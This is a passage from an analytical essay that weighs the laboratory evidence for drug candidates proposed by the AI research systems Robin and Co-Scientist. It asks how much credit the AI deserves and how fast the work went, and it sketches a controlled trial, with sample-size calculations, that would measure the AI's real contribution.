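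The experiment measured RNA, and an increase in RNA is several steps away from a healthier retina. More RNA usually leads to more protein, but the cells may not have made much extra protein within a few hours. The protein then has to reach the cell's surface and pump out more fat. The preprint doesn't report measuring the ABCA1 protein or the cholesterol leaving the cells, so the threefold increase shows only that the gene was more active.

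The cause of the rise is also unclear. Blocking ROCK might switch on ABCA1 directly, or cells might make more of the pump because they have swallowed more. Ghareeb and colleagues say further work must establish whether the changes are specific to Y-27632 or would follow any treatment that greatly increases phagocytosis. One test would be to give cells Y-27632 without any particles. If ABCA1 still rose, extra swallowing couldn't be the reason.

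ABCA1 may have nothing to do with the increase in phagocytosis. Earlier studies explained that increase through changes in the cell's skeleton, which don't require new gene activity. To test this, researchers could delete ABCA1 and see whether Y-27632 still helps the cells swallow debris and clear the fat. They would need to feed the cells outer segments rather than *E. coli*, which contains no cholesterol.

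Ghareeb and colleagues argue that ABCA1 is relevant because it belongs to the same family as ABCA4, a known target in macular degeneration, and because it passes fats to apolipoprotein E, which other researchers have proposed as a target in dry AMD. Clinical Laboratory International describes ABCA1 as already linked to susceptibility to the disease. These connections make ABCA1 a reasonable gene to study next. But a long list of changed genes will often include a few with some link to the disease, so finding one is weaker evidence than predicting it.

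Finch also found changes in groups of genes involved in the cell's skeleton, in signalling by small GTPases and in autophagy, the process by which cells recycle their own parts. A biologist would expect the first two changes, because a small GTPase switches ROCK on and ROCK controls the skeleton, so they mainly confirm that the drug had its usual effect. The autophagy result is more interesting because it could mean the cells also digest more, but again the team measured only RNA.

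The cells in this sequencing experiment received Y-27632, and the results section places the sequencing before the ripasudil test. The preprint's abstract, however, describes the experiment as explaining how ripasudil increases phagocytosis. Ripasudil may well have the same effect on ABCA1, since it blocks the same enzyme, but the preprint contains no sequencing data for it.

### Primary cells and KL001 in the published version

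One weakness of the preprint is that its results in ARPE-19 cells might depend on a peculiarity of that cell line. The *Nature* paper addresses this with tests in primary human RPE cells, which FutureHouse calls stem cells. FutureHouse doesn't say in its announcements which compounds the team tested in the new cells, how large the effects were or how many donors the cells came from. The number of donors matters because a drug that works in one person's cells may not work in another's. If the donors were healthy, the tests also wouldn't show whether the drugs help cells from people with AMD.

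Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry *Robin (FutureHouse)* describes KL001 as the second hit after ripasudil. KL001 acts on cryptochrome, a protein that helps run the cell's daily clock. Phagocytosis in the eye peaks soon after light returns in the morning, so a compound that shifts the clock could plausibly change how much the cells engulf.

KL001 is a hit for Robin that doesn't depend on ROCK. Ghareeb and colleagues are careful to write that Robin "proposed a mechanism". Showing that KL001 increases phagocytosis is much easier than showing that it does so through the circadian clock.

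In the preprint's protocol, researchers exposed the cells to each drug for about four hours, a sixth of a daily cycle, and used KL001 at 50 μM. If the published result comes from the same protocol, KL001 could have acted on something in the cell other than cryptochrome. The clocks of cells in a dish also drift out of sync unless researchers reset them together, and the preprint doesn't describe a reset. Researchers could test the explanation better by removing cryptochrome from the cells and checking whether KL001 still works. They could also add KL001 at different points in the cycle, since a drug that acts through the clock should have different effects at different times of day.

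Since nobody has used KL001 in humans, its value for now is as a clue about the biology.

### Criticism and the next tests

Most of the early criticism concerned Robin's novelty and autonomy rather than the cell experiments. Tran reported in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania who had no part in the work, was sceptical of the claim to have automated discovery and stressed the need for human oversight and validation. He found the team's tools interesting, however. FutureHouse agreed that ripasudil needs further validation before anyone can consider it a viable treatment.

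Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, told Tran that people could debate how obvious the idea was, but that "it will be helpful for patients at the end of the pipeline". That is a prediction about clinical trials, and an increase of 75% to 89% in a four-hour cell test is weak evidence for it.

A good independent replication would use RPE cells from several older donors, some with AMD, and feed the cells outer segments. It would test ripasudil and Y-27632 over the same range of doses, with coded labels so the analyst doesn't know which wells got which drug. If ripasudil still increased phagocytosis at 1 μM, and the cells digested the extra debris, the case for testing it in animals would be much stronger.

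Researchers would also have to find out whether enough ripasudil reaches the RPE cells, which lie behind the retina at the back of the eye. Glaucoma patients take the drug as eye drops, which need to act only at the front of the eye. The drops may deliver far less than 100 μM to the RPE cells.

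## How much of the result can be credited to the AI

A laboratory deciding whether to use Robin needs to know what the same scientists would have proposed and found without it, given the same time and ordinary tools. Those tools now include a general chatbot as well as a literature database. Even if ripasudil one day helps people with dry AMD, the laboratory couldn't learn this from the drug's success.

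A positive experiment supports a hypothesis because the result would probably have been different if the hypothesis were false. It doesn't show that anyone needed Robin to reach the hypothesis, because the cells respond in the same way whoever proposed the drug. What the system added is a difference between two numbers:

Contribution = hits with the system − hits without it

Suppose a laboratory tests ten drugs proposed by an AI system and three work. If the laboratory's usual methods would have found two working drugs in the same time, the system added only one. If they would have found four, using the system left the laboratory with one fewer. Both teams measured how many of their system's proposals worked. The only laboratory evidence on what the usual methods would have found is the pair of liver targets that Gary Peltz chose himself, neither of which worked.

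Credit can't always be divided into shares, either. For example, an oncologist working alone might find one useful drug, five random picks from Co-Scientist's list might also include one, and the oncologist choosing from the list might find three. Removing either the list or the oncologist would then mean finding two fewer drugs. Those losses add up to four, which is more than the three drugs found. So no single percentage of the discovery belongs to the AI, but we can still say that without it the oncologist would have found one drug instead of three.

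José Penadés and his colleagues solved the bacterial problem without Co-Scientist, so we know part of what would have happened without it. Google DeepMind writes that the system's insight would have saved them years if Penadés could have gone back in time with it. But Co-Scientist worked from the team's own 2023 paper, which was published less than two years before the 2024 test. With the same input, the system could have saved them less than two years.

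### What people decided

In both projects, people made decisions that could have changed the result.

| Decision | Co-Scientist | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the goal | Scientists wrote the research goals and, for the bacterial question, a page of background | Researchers named the disease, and Robin chose which mechanism to target |
| Screening proposals | The team filtered drugs by gene-dependency score, and an oncologist removed implausible proposals before the rating study | Experts compared pairs of drugs, and their choices shaped the AI judge's instructions |
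| Choosing what to test | Experts picked eight leukaemia drugs and three of 15 liver targets | Researchers took the judge's top five in the first round and ten drugs from the second list |
| Setting up or changing the test | Laboratories used their own cell lines and organoids | Researchers swapped retinal debris for bacterial particles, picked the cell line and set the doses |
| Analysing the data | Scientists did this, since Co-Scientist had no data-analysis agent | Experts wrote the analysis agent's instructions, and a person aligned the RNA sequences |
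| Running the experiments | People | People |

The manual work takes little credit away from either system, because somebody has to pipette the drugs whichever list they come from. The choice of what to test matters much more. There are 142,506 ways to pick five drugs from a list of 30, and oncologists made that choice for leukaemia. A good result could mean that the list was good, that the oncologists were good at spotting the best drugs on it, or both.

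Robin deserves more credit for its first-round drugs, because the researchers followed the judge's ranking. For the second round, which yielded ripasudil, Ghareeb and colleagues say they tested ten of the drugs Robin proposed but don't explain how they chose them.

People also decided when to stop Robin's cycle, which according to the preprint continues until a human is satisfied with a drug candidate. Most laboratories work this way, but each extra round adds another chance of success by luck. If each round had a 20% chance of producing an attractive candidate by luck, five rounds would produce at least one 67% of the time. FutureHouse reported two rounds, so the effect is probably small here. It would be larger for a laboratory that kept going for a year and then published only the successful candidate.

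Credit is easier to assign when a team records who did what. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study scientists and their AI agents as one system, does this for a result in complexity theory. A theorist had a theorem but no time to write it up. Google's Gemini 3 Pro planned the paper, drafted it and expanded the proofs over eight prompts. The theorist pointed out missing earlier work and corrected a false assumption in one of the lemmas. Readers can reasonably guess from this account that the theorem would probably have remained unpublished without Gemini, and that the paper would have contained an error if the theorist hadn't corrected it. They can rarely make such a specific guess from the accounts of Co-Scientist and Robin.

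### Robin's claim and Google's

Ghareeb and colleagues write that Robin produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans, data analyses and data figures in the main text of their preprint. Taken literally, this is mostly right, but it needs qualifying. The plans were outlines, and the team acknowledges that Robin doesn't yet write protocols precise enough for a laboratory to follow. The data analyses depended on instructions from experts, and a person also analysed the same data for the supplement. According to the captions, a human reformatted the example plots for publication.

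The preprint's abstract describes Robin's approach as "semi-autonomous" but also calls Robin the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a new drug candidate. "Semi-autonomous" is more accurate, because people did all the validation work of growing cells, adding drugs and measuring the response.

In its May 2026 announcement, Google DeepMind takes a more modest position. It describes Co-Scientist as "a partner in research, not a replacement" for expertise, and makes users responsible for how they use its output. Nature Asia likewise presents both systems as tools to assist researchers. This "scientist in the loop" position fits what happened in the Co-Scientist experiments. If the product is a scientist working with Co-Scientist, a fair test would compare that scientist's work with and without it, but the team did not run that comparison.

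In a commentary published alongside the two papers in *Nature*, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine sees a shift towards "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step" (quoted in Clinical Laboratory International). An AI involved in every step may still make a difference at only one or two of them. Elemento also thinks the systems go further than earlier work on autonomous chemistry and protein design because they connect hypotheses with the analysis of experimental data. That connection is clearer in Robin than in Co-Scientist, because Robin received its own results back.

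Who wrote a hypothesis is a separate question from whether researchers would have reached it without the AI. Robin could have written an entire proposal that any eye researcher would have quickly made, in which case it added almost nothing. Or it could have contributed a single line that led a laboratory to pursue an idea nobody there would have considered. The count of human steps in the table shows how autonomous a system was, but judging whether it was useful requires comparing its hypotheses with what researchers propose without it.

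### Did the systems make science faster?

In Google's first announcement, Gottweis and Natarajan promised to "accelerate the clock speed" of discovery. Most of the durations the two teams have reported are for reaching a hypothesis or completing an analysis, such as two days for the bacterial question and less than two hours for the thinking part of one Robin cycle.

The Robin team estimates that this thinking would have taken humans 900 hours. Taken at face value, that means Robin did it more than 450 times faster, but the project as a whole sped up much less. At 40 hours a week, 900 hours is 22.5 weeks of one person's time. The project took about 11 weeks from first idea to submitted paper, so without Robin it would have taken about 34 weeks, or three times as long. If the 900 hours apply to each of the two rounds of drugs, it would have taken five times as long. A threefold speed-up is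 still a big improvement, but if ripasudil needs another ten years of development, the 22.5 weeks saved would be only about 4% of the total.

The 900 hours may also be the wrong comparison. Robin reviewed about 550 papers for dry AMD, which would take a person most of that time at an hour and a half each. A specialist who wanted five drugs to test would start with the drugs they already knew, read perhaps 20 papers rather than 550, and ask a colleague. Their list might be worse than Robin's, but it would take only a week or so, and Robin's time should be compared with that week.

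Checking an AI system's report also takes time. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leaders of the Co-Scientist project, told Google DeepMind's interviewers that one hallucinated claim on page ten "can invalidate the whole thing". Finding such a claim can require a scientist with deep expertise. If a system saves a scientist 40 hours of reading but its report takes 15 hours to check, the net saving is 25 hours.

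Newer systems have somewhat better evidence on speed because people did the same task. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenScientist, an open-source system that analyses biomedical data. Scripps AI Enablement reports that it finished in 40 minutes an Alzheimer's analysis that had originally taken scientists several weeks. However, the analysis was prespecified, so somebody had already decided what to measure and how, which is often the slow part. 张 (2026), in the Chinese-language news report *通用生物医学AI智能体可自主执行科研任务*, describes a similar comparison on a wider range of tasks. Biomni, a biomedical agent from Stanford, was reportedly as accurate as experts and clearly faster, though the tasks covered only a small part of biomedical research.

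All this assumes that coming up with hypotheses is what slows science down. In its May announcement, Google DeepMind described the search for ideas as "a significant bottleneck". Two months later, it wrote in an essay that most scientists have no shortage of ideas and that testing is the slow part: "the lab sets the pace". Both statements can be true if ideas are plentiful but good ones are scarce. Even so, the second suggests that the time taken to reach a hypothesis is usually the wrong thing to measure.

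A laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a month benefits from an AI system if more of those ten turn out to be right, whether the system writes 20 hypotheses a month or 20,000. If the system raises the share that are right from 15% to 30%, the laboratory finds an average of three working drugs a month instead of one and a half, even if nobody thinks faster. The claim that AI accelerates discovery is therefore mostly a claim about this hit rate, which an experiment can test.

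### The missing experiment

An experiment to measure how much the AI contributed would compare hypotheses from the full system, a plain language model with web search, human experts, and random choice. Comparing the full system with the plain model would show whether the agents and the tournament add anything, and comparing it with the experts would show whether it does better than the people it is supposed to help. Random choice would give the background hit rate, which is needed to interpret the other three results.

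Drug repurposing for cancer would suit this well, because the same kind of cell-viability test works for many cancers. The Co-Scientist team already had a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 33 types of cancer. If it asked each source for its five best drugs for each of 24 cancers, it would have 120 hypotheses per source and 480 in total. Asking for five drugs for each of 24 cancers is better than asking for 120 drugs for one cancer, because nobody would normally test a system's 120th choice.

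A few rules would keep the comparison fair:

- Every source chooses from the same list of drugs, after the organisers have removed any that researchers have already tested against that cancer. If Co-Scientist's drugs pass through a gene-dependency filter, so do everyone else's.
- The experts get a realistic amount of time, say two days per cancer, with their usual databases. A first guess over coffee wouldn't count.
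- All the proposals go into one short format with the drug, its target and two sentences of reasoning. Nobody removes any of them afterwards, unless the same blinded person screens all four lists.
- The laboratory sees only code numbers, scatters the four sources' drugs across the same plates and sets doses by one rule.
- The team writes down in advance what counts as a hit, including how much less the drug must harm healthy cells, and repeats every hit in a fresh batch of cells.

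When two sources propose the same drug, the laboratory tests it once and counts the result for both. If one prompt to a plain model produces most of Co-Scientist's drugs, then the agents weren't needed to find them, whether or not the drugs work. A team can check this overlap in an afternoon without lab work. For Robin, the team would have to use a model trained before May 2025, because later models may have been trained on the preprint, which mentions ripasudil.

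The organisers could also have an AI judge rank all 480 proposals and see whether its ranking predicts which drugs work. The random drugs would make this a better test because they would include many that the judge would rank near the bottom.

#### How many hypotheses it takes

The number of hypotheses needed depends on how big a difference the trial has to detect. For two hit rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is:

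Hypotheses per source = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). For hit rates of 30% and 15%, the part in square brackets is 0.21 + 0.1275 = 0.3375, and the squared difference is 0.0225. The result is 118, and a slightly more precise formula gives about 120.

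| Hit rate of the comparison | Hit rate of the system | Hypotheses per source |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20% | about 900 |
| 15% | 30% | about 120 |
| 15% | 45% | about 35 |

Doubling the hit rate from 15% to 30% would be an excellent result for an AI system, but detecting it reliably takes 120 hypotheses from each source. The Co-Scientist team tested eight drugs for leukaemia. With eight drugs from each source, an exact test would detect that doubling only about 2% of the time.

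Comparing the system with three alternatives also gives it three chances to win by luck. Using a stricter threshold to allow for this raises the number to about 160 per source, or 640 in all. A team with less money could drop one of the sources, but random choice is the one that shows how easy the test is. I expect most such teams would be tempted to drop it because it looks like a waste of wells.

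### Is a trial this large feasible?

The Co-Scientist team considers large-scale laboratory validation infeasible, and for some hypotheses it plainly is. A specialist laboratory needed years to confirm the explanation of how the bacterial elements spread, and nobody is going to do that 480 times. The liver organoids are an intermediate case. Peltz's laboratory tested 25 drugs on them, following the organoids for days or weeks per drug.

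The objection is much weaker for drugs tested on cancer cells. Testing 480 drug–cancer pairs at eight doses, three times each, takes 11,520 wells, or 30 standard 384-well plates, plus controls. Growing 24 kinds of cancer cell at once is inconvenient, and recruiting 24 specialists for two days each would be expensive. But projects such as PRISM have run far larger screens, so the obstacles are effort and money, and Google could afford it.

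Keeping the trial cheap means testing a narrow question. A system that finds more drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish may be no better at explaining how bacteria evolve, or even at finding drugs that help patients. This limitation applies equally to the laboratory results that both teams published, and those results have no comparison group.

A different kind of trial would randomise scientists instead of hypotheses. Google DeepMind already funds laboratory experiments by independent scientists and gives them access to Co-Scientist. It could fund every qualified applicant and choose at random who gets the system in the first year. Comparing the two groups' findings would answer the counterfactual question almost directly. The comparison would also account for the time scientists spend checking the system's output and the good ideas they might have had if they hadn't been reading it.

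Five hypotheses from one scientist are not five independent results, since a good scientist will tend to pick several good ones. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (hypotheses per scientist − 1) × correlation between them

If each scientist contributes five hypotheses, with a correlation of 0.1 among them, the design effect is 1.4. Each group then needs 168 hypotheses instead of 120, or about 34 scientists. The trial would need about 68 scientists. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas in language processing, and a laboratory project is far more expensive than 100 hours of programming. The control group could use ordinary chatbots, which by late 2026 are much stronger than the models inside the published Co-Scientist, so the gap between the groups may well be smaller than it would have been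 in 2025.

### What later studies have added

Google's follow-up paper, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026), reports more laboratory work but no trial of this kind. It describes the extended Co-Scientist's use in materials science, biology and computer science. In materials science, the system designed a safer recipe for an MXene, one of a family of very thin layered materials. The experiment produced a layered material that resembles the target, though its atomic structure is still unconfirmed. According to a Japanese summary on TechFeed, this took 25 rounds of human feedback. With that much help, it is hard to say what the researchers would have achieved in 25 attempts without the system.

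The system also adapted recipes for three semiconductor films to the laboratory's equipment, and each film grew on the first attempt. How impressive this is depends on whether such films usually take two attempts in a new reactor or ten. Other laboratories have grown all three materials for years, so comparing the system's recipes with the published ones would have been easy.

The biology result is easier to judge. Co-Scientist predicted how engineered *E. coli* would swarm at different concentrations of a chemical that switches on the engineered genes, and its predictions matched unpublished measurements. As in the test on mobile DNA, the system couldn't look up the answer. Here the answer was a set of measurements, so there is less room to argue about whether the prediction was close enough.

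TechFeed describes the materials work as led by people, the biology as collaborative and the computer science as fully autonomous. The system had the most freedom where a computer can check the answer, which is sensible. However, the most autonomous results therefore provide the least evidence about wet-laboratory science, where credit is hardest to assign.

Schmidgall's team ran one large blinded study, in which 30 experts wrote 450 reviews of papers the system had generated from start to finish. The team found that Co-Scientist's reliability modules reduced hallucination and plagiarism. This is evidence that these modules are useful, and it comes from a much larger study than the original expert study, which covered 11 goals. But the experts were reviewing papers, and a paper can be free of hallucination and plagiarism even if its hypothesis is wrong.

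Two tests in the evaluation of OpenScientist are worth copying. The system built a survival model, which Roberts and colleagues tested on a group of patients whose data the system hadn't seen. They also gave the system randomised data on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, to check whether it would report equally strong discoveries when any pattern was an accident. The signal was weaker than in the real data, which is reassuring, though a weaker signal could still be substantial. In another of the five case studies, the system's results agreed with an independent human analysis in a blinded comparison that the team had specified in advance.

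That last study is about as close as anyone has come to the right design, but it still measures agreement between the system and a human analyst. If the analyst reaches the same conclusion, the system has saved time but hasn't found anything the analyst would have missed. None of the five studies compares what researchers discover with and without the system.

In an August 2026 review of the field, Zitnik and four co-authors describe the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". They propose that scientists choose the experiments while the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis it tested. If such a record included the failures and the untested ideas, it would establish the denominator of every hit rate, but it wouldn't provide a comparison group.

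Simulated laboratories may offer a cheaper way to compare a full AI system with a plain model and a random strategy, because a team could run each one hundreds of times for the price of the computing. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests AI scientists on digital copies of real laboratories, where the system proposes an experiment and receives a simulated result. About 76% of the results came from the laboratory's records or from calculators calibrated on the same laboratory's data. The rest needed extrapolation, and on six tasks, switching to an equally plausible extrapolation method changed between 12% and 44% of the calculators' outputs. Simulated results would therefore be least trustworthy for experiments unlike those the laboratory had already done, including the unusual ideas that a hypothesis generator is supposed to provide.
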